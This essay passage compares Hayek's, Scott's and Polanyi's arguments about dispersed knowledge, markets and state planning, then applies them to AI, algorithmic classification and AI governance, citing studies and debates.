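Reamer gives the example of eggs. Someone who buys them from a neighbour can see how she keeps her hens, and may pay extra because of it. In a supermarket, the same person sees only a price and perhaps the words "free range", and might be appalled by a visit to the farm. Hayek's canner did not need to know why tin had become scarce, but an egg buyer may care a great deal whether eggs became cheap because of better feed or smaller cages. Reamer therefore thinks Hayek begs the question when he says that prices pass on the "most essential" information, because what counts as essential is open to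 political dispute.

The neighbour's price is no more informative than the supermarket's, but the buyer also knows about the hens from looking over the fence. Long supply chains remove this other source of information, though distance does not always do so. Tim Worstall, who trades in an obscure metal, commented on one of Farrell's posts that his market consists of 20 to 200 people from Germany to Japan. He has never met many of them, but they deal with one another for years and know whom to trust.

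DeLong's best-known retort is that people bought the tasteless "rubber tomatoes" that growers bred for machine picking because they were cheap. That is a fair reply about tomatoes, because anyone who eats one knows how it tastes and can decide whether the saving was worth it. It would not work for eggs, because buyers can't learn how a hen was kept by eating its egg. It also doesn't cover harm to other people, such as polluted water. Hayek accepted that governments should regulate pollution, so he did not think prices included everything that matters.

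### Who sets the standard

Timothy B. Lee defended Hayek in Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes*. He says that Hayek never claimed markets were better than other bottom-up institutions, and that Hayek described the price system as "just one of those formations" that people had stumbled upon. Lee adds that all large-scale cooperation discards some knowledge, so what matters is how much is discarded and which. He trusts competition to settle this, because if one firm sells rubber tomatoes, another can sell better ones under a stricter standard. He warns that if a government fixes a bad standard, the market may never recover.

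Chicago provides evidence for and against him. In the early 1850s its merchants could not agree whether a bushel of corn should weigh 56 or 60 pounds, so they used both, with separate prices, until the 60-pound bushel became standard. But a single Board set the wheat grades, the state gave it legal powers in 1859, and farmers could not easily take their grain elsewhere. By 1870 each of the city's seventeen elevators received grain from only one railway, and the few partnerships that ran them acted more or less together. Illinois took over inspection in 1871 after a scandal about misgraded oats. Within three years, ports from Baltimore to Montreal accepted Chicago's grades without dispute. Lee would not have predicted this result under state inspection, though traders had designed the system that the state took over.

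In his rejoinder, *How Do You Like Those Tomatoes?*, Farrell (2010) argued that competition selects good standards only if firms do not much mind which one prevails. They usually care a great deal, because whoever controls a standard can set the rules for everyone else. Lee had cited the internet's protocols as a product of competition, and Farrell countered with a study by Daniel Drezner, who concluded that the winning protocol reflected what governments wanted. However, a commenter who seemed to have industry experience recalled that firms had built the officially approved alternative and hardly anybody bought it.

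### The firm as a planner

Hayek knew that large firms plan internally. He wrote that the head of any organisation must want its members to use knowledge that the head lacks, and so should leave the details to them. He worried less about firms than about states because employees can leave, and because a badly organised firm should lose out to a better one.

Scott did not trust competition to weed out bad organisation. He quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who argued that owners may choose a less productive way of working if it gives them more control. To take an invented example, suppose skilled weavers make cloth worth 100 a day. They are hard to replace, so they take 70 and leave the owner 30. The owner then splits the work into simple tasks under supervision. Output falls to 95, but the new workers accept 50 and the supervisors cost 10, so the owner now keeps 35.

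Competition should undo this. The weavers could rent looms elsewhere, pay the lender 35, and still have 65 to share, which is more than the 50 their replacements get. If nobody will lend to them, the less productive workshop survives. Marglin's argument therefore depends on such an obstacle, which Reamer presents as a possibility without measuring how often it arises. Reamer also cites the anarchist writer Kevin Carson, who argues that employees have little reason to share improvements when the gains go to the owners, and that firms then waste money monitoring them. DeLong replies that attempts to turn workers into automatons usually fail, and that firms that value skill take business from those that don't. Both sides offer only examples, so DeLong's verdict of "undemonstrated" seems right here, but it also applies to his own optimism.

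### Coercion and wealth

The political theorist Jacob Levy, in *Letters to the Editor*, identifies a difference unrelated to markets. Hayek's planners fail to learn what they need to know from their offices, while Scott's planners remake society until they can know it, and often succeed. Tanzania's villagisation solved part of the government's knowledge problem but harmed the villagers. Hayek's argument implies that such a plan will work badly, but it explains less about what officials destroy to make the plan workable.

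Levy admires the book, but wants Scott to say when markets make a society more uniform on their own and when they do so with a state's help. By Scott's own account, tax collectors often forced peasants to start using cash. The square fields of the American Midwest, which Scott treats as a case of high modernism in commercial farming, came from a government programme of expropriation and resettlement. A high price for land does put pressure on a farmer to sell, but Levy thinks this is morally very different from the pressure that the Union Army put on American Indians.

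In his 2010 reply to critics at Cato Unbound, Scott concedes that standardisation may bring massive gains in wealth and freedom even though it loses knowledge, and says that what matters is how coercive it is. He places official ethnic categories, like the one the Dutch imposed in Batavia, near the coercive end. Common law is in the middle, since local magistrates and custom can alter it, though tenants and labourers have little say. Language is the least coercive, because any speaker can coin a word that others take up, and academies mostly fail to control it. Scott suggests aiming for institutions "more like languages and less like markets".

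In the same reply, Scott endorses "Polanyi" on land and labour, which Scott calls commodity names for nature and human life. He means Karl Polanyi, Michael's elder brother, who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944). According to Farrell, Scott has called it the most important book he ever read. Karl complained that long-distance markets become detached from the societies around them and then reshape those societies, which is a different subject from Michael's tacit knowledge.

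Scott also finds the Hayekian case for small traders in competitive markets "a strong one", but he rejects it where wealth buys power. He says early Malay states began as pirate bands that seized a narrow stretch of river and charged passing traders a toll. He thinks large firms behave similarly, using lobbying, lawyers and influence over regulators to turn uncertain profits into guaranteed ones, although they also produce things and often fail to get their monopoly. He adds that an Indian who sells a kidney to buy food has, strictly speaking, made a voluntary choice. Even if Hayek is entirely right about dispersed knowledge, that does not answer these objections. Reamer notes that Hayek deplored firms that used the state to escape competition, but thinks he gave too little thought to whether market economies can avoid this.

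A government can curb such firms only if it can see what they are doing. DeLong illustrates this in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* with a story from the year 542. The emperor Justinian complained that landlords were hiring away his soldiers to intimidate their tenants. He could not see what happened on the estates, and one of the greatest landlords, Flavius Apion, had headed Justinian's bureaucracy. Illinois had more success with grain elevators. Its 1870 constitution required Chicago's elevator operators to publish every week how much grain of each grade they held. Until then, they had been speculating in grain, usually in secret, using figures no other trader could see.

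## Applying the three arguments to algorithms and AI governance

Illinois had to put a clause in its constitution before it could learn how much grain the elevators held. Walmart has tracked what each of its shops sells from its Arkansas headquarters since the late 1980s, when it linked them by satellite. Artificial intelligence (AI) could extend this kind of central monitoring much further, and economists, sociologists and political scientists disagree about how far.

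### Can AI collect what planners could not?

Hayek wanted the person on the spot to decide because nobody else had the relevant knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running two cafés in a chain. Each party makes an effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns the ovens could leave and bake alone, which improves their bargaining position and so gives them more reason to make the effort.

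As long as only the café managers know what to bake, headquarters gains nothing by owning the ovens, because it cannot use them without the managers. Taking the ovens away would only discourage the managers, so the managers should own them. *Codification* turns what people know into rules, records or model weights that others can copy. Headquarters can then own the knowledge as well as the ovens, and whether it should depends on how much it gains by running the cafés together.

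The model settles this with two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the share of that value the manager could realise without headquarters. Each party's payment is the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the three might join the business. There are six orders. In two of them the manager joins last, and ownership makes no difference. In one, the manager joins when only headquarters is there, and extra effort adds λv if headquarters owns both cafés or v if it owns neither. In the other three the manager arrives before headquarters, and extra effort adds αv if the manager owns the café and nothing otherwise. Managers therefore try harder under central ownership when

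λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Headquarters always tries at least as hard when it owns everything, so centralisation is guaranteed to produce more if λ is above the threshold. It can still produce more when λ is below the threshold if the extra effort at headquarters makes up for discouraged managers.

AI can also help headquarters handle more information. If a chain has N similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

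λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.41 if headquarters can follow only 50 cafés, but about 1.20 if it can follow all 100. Polanyi's overloaded directorate faced the same limit on how much it could follow.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge is hard to codify, such as how to handle a very rare case or read a customer's face, and that laws may keep people in charge of some decisions. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. As early evidence, they cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, which used software in the 1980s to schedule when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of that rise came before the AI they are writing about, so at best it shows the effect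 of ordinary computers.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge could instead flow from the centre to local businesses. He points out that in a franchise, a manual already covers much of what the local outlet does, while the marketing and supply-chain skills that are hard to copy are often at headquarters. AI could let the owner of a single restaurant forecast demand as well as a chain does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that this can happen, but think centralisation will still prevail where outlets depend heavily on one another.

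Goldfarb's point fits their formula. If AI lets managers do more alone and α rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.5. The model doesn't predict whether AI will raise λ or α faster. Goldfarb is also right to question drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of a firm. Hayek already accepted that firms plan internally, and a café chain run entirely by AI would still buy its flour at a market price.

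There is good evidence that AI can pass skill from one worker to another. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. Their employer introduced an AI assistant, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, that suggested replies agents could edit or ignore. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early large language model (software trained to predict text). The assistant's developer trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

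Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare each agent's change in performance with that of colleagues still waiting. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or about 15 per cent, from an average of 1.97. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 per cent. Agents with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents kept some of the gain when the software broke down, so the agents had learned something from it.

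The software learned from examples of the best agents' work, so nobody had to ask them to explain it. Polanyi thought people acquire skills that no manual can teach in the same way. But these agents did their whole job in typed text, which left a nearly complete record of their skill, while Mat Isa's work with ants left no such record. The company also codified its agents' skill without taking decisions away from them, so the study supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's claim about codification but not their claim about centralisation.

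The best customer-support agents gained little speed from the AI assistant, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. They still followed its suggestions increasingly often, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from. If so, the software discourages a skill it depends on, much as Scott said of formal schemes in general.

A randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba found a larger drawback. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that customers gave higher ratings on average when customer-service agents had AI help, but were about as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents used the suggestions less than others, so they were probably not copying bad advice. Ni and colleagues think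 the tool disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

### Is algorithmic classification still legibility?

The officials Scott describes chose their categories first and then sorted people and trees into them. Fourcade and Gordon argue in *Learning Like a State* (2020) that machine learning can reverse this order. Their "dataist state" gathers whatever data it can and uses software to find the groups. Brasília's planners gave each zone a fixed use. By contrast, Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, proposed a development on Toronto's waterfront that would use sensors to reassign a street to bicycles or pedestrians as demand changed. It later abandoned the project.

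Finer categories still leave things out. Fourcade and Gordon discuss an Italian tool, the *redditometro*, that compares what people spend with the income they declare. It might catch a shopkeeper who takes cash and buys an expensive car, but it would miss a billionaire with an offshore trust, who is unlikely to spend more than he declares. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) gives a milder example, a music service that records what someone is playing but not whether they are working or seeing friends. The paper proposes using language models to make such context legible, which would also let the service observe its listeners much more closely.

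In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) are more concerned with whether people can contest decisions made about them. They use *high-tech modernism* to mean the use of machine learning to sort people and allocate things to them. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used sex, race and neighbourhood to decide who got credit, and anyone could see on a map which districts they avoided. After the law forbade this, lenders turned to individual scores, and some now use even a phone's average battery level. Racial gaps persist, but people rejected over signals like these don't know what they have in common, so they can't find one another and organise as easily as residents of a blacklisted district can.

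*Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a move from variables to patterns. A statistician uses named variables such as sex or race, which people can argue about, whereas a neural network forms its own features by adjusting millions or more numerical weights until its errors shrink. Amazon once trained a hiring tool on past applications with the applicants' sex removed, but the tool inferred it from other details and marked women down. Törnberg and colleagues conclude that patterns like these cannot become the subject of politics, because they don't match any category people recognise.

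That conclusion is too strong, since the Amazon case became a public scandal once people learned how the tool rated women. American employment law has also let workers challenge practices with unequal effects since 1971, even if the employer's rule never mentions race. But people who want to contest the new categories still need to know the old ones, such as applicants' race or sex, to show that the effects are unequal.

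The new categories depend partly on goals that the software's owners choose. Amazon chose to predict which applicants resembled people it had liked before, and Farrell and Fourcade note that social media companies choose to maximise the time users spend on their sites. Prussian officials likewise chose to see a forest as a yearly income. This is still legibility in Scott's sense because the owner sets the goal, and only the intermediate categories, which the software works out itself, have become harder to understand.

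Many public systems are much cruder than this. Idaho used a budget tool to decide how much care adults with developmental disabilities would get through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people who are poor or disabled. An assessor recorded each person's needs on a standard form, and a formula turned the answers into a yearly budget. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply, though the people's needs had not changed. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret.

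Fourcade and Gordon report that it took four years and a class action on behalf of four thousand people to trace the cause to a series of gross mistakes in a simple spreadsheet. Richard Eppink, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer on the case, said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its past records because of errors before it derived the formula. The budgets therefore did not reflect what those records showed about the cost of care, or any need that the form had no box for. People could appeal their budgets, but they could not show that the formula was wrong without seeing it. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated their right to due process.

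Idaho's formula was opaque because officials kept it secret, and publishing it would have exposed the mistakes much sooner. But a claimant would learn almost nothing from the published weights of a neural network. They would need to be able to run the system, change one answer at a time and see how the budget changed.

### Scott against technocracy, and the replies

In "Why I Am Not a Technocrat" (2019), the economist Glen Weyl attacked *technocracy*, by which he meant leaving policy to experts trained in formal methods while the public judges only the final results. Weyl had designed markets and voting systems himself. He argued that citizens have information a design needs, but that this information often won't reach the designers in time, and the design usually has no way to take it in. He therefore wanted experts to explain their designs in terms outsiders could criticise.

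The US government's 2016–17 auction of television frequencies illustrates the danger. Leading economists designed it with great care, but before it began, private-equity firms bought dozens of stations. An owner of several stations can keep some out of the auction to raise the price of the rest, a risk that a broadcaster could have explained without any mathematics.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in "Contra Weyl on Technocracy" (2021) that Weyl had conflated separate things. A formal rule need not mean control from above, and it can limit officials' use of their own judgement. For example, a published formula for drawing electoral districts gives the governing party less room to cheat than a committee of its allies. Alexander is right, but his defence works only for rules that outsiders can check. Idaho's formula limited caseworkers' discretion, but it also hid the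 mistakes of the people who wrote it.

In 2020, Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Wired* that AI is an ideology rather than a technology. They objected that treating software as an independent mind hides the many people whose work and data it relies on.

Others hope that AI will replace much of the bureaucracy. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi discuss a proposal by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier in which a single vast system, as capable as people at every task, does a government's work quickly and without emotion. Bullock and his co-authors admit that such a state might be harder to scrutinise and leave less room for liberty. Farrell and Shalizi also quote Dean Ball, who later drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball observed that a chief executive's order gets distorted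 at every layer of management, and predicted that millions of AI agents would carry it out in unison.

The problem Ball describes is real. Farrell and Shalizi themselves mention Chinese provincial officials who falsify the growth figures on which Beijing judges them, and they expect such officials to learn to slant the documents that an AI reads as well. But they concede that a language model could connect paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics gathered in Florida, which would ease Hayek's problem inside a large organisation. It could also translate between branches of the armed forces that use the same words differently, though some of those differences exist because the branches do different things.

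Their best objection concerns conflicting aims. In the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A better model could forecast the results of each way of dividing supplies, but somebody would still have to decide how much each need mattered. Farrell and Shalizi add that officials make such choices at every level, so a leader cannot settle them all in advance. This objection would hold however capable AI became. It shows that the choice is political and that voters need some way to challenge it, but not that human officials choose well.

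Farrell and Shalizi's claims about what models cannot do are weaker. They say that statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, and handle novel cases badly. This no longer holds as a general limit. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in a plane that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The customer-support study also found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, where agents had little experience but the software had enough examples. The software offered no suggestions on the rarest problems.

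Nobody can check a decision to grant an exception for an unusual benefits claim the way mathematicians can check a proof. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model's output may not show that a case differs from those in its training data. An official who relied on the model would then have trouble telling a sound decision from a bad one.

Opponents of AI regulation also draw on Hayek. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has long argued that regulators cannot know in advance which uses of a technology will prove harmful, so they should mostly allow experimentation and address harms as they appear. The history of the European Union's AI Act partly supports his argument. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to add rules for models with no particular use. The final law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its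 training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An outsider can count these operations in place of something harder to measure, as French officials counted doors and windows to tax houses. The threshold leaves out the computation a model does when it answers, which developers can increase to make the model more capable. However, the European Commission can change the threshold and can classify models below it as posing a systemic risk.

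Thierer's approach suits small, reversible harms, because people can learn from them. It suits large or permanent harms much less well, especially when they fall on people who had no part in the experiment. Developers know more than regulators, which is also a reason to make them report what they know, as Illinois did with its elevators.

The same arguments count against AI companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying the industry is "building a brain for the world", and they warn that firms with great economic power could also gain political power through lobbying and control over information. A company that decides how one model should answer people in every country lacks local knowledge, just as a ministry does. Farrell and Shalizi cite Chinese models trained to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and note that officials who rely on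 such a model may also miss what it leaves out.

The companies' best defence is competition. Goldfarb argues that rival developers, and open models that others can adapt, would limit how much power any of them gains. Competition protects customers, who can switch to another model, but it does much less for someone whose benefits depend on a model that a government agency has chosen. The people in Idaho, for example, would have had to move to another state to have their claims assessed with a better spreadsheet.
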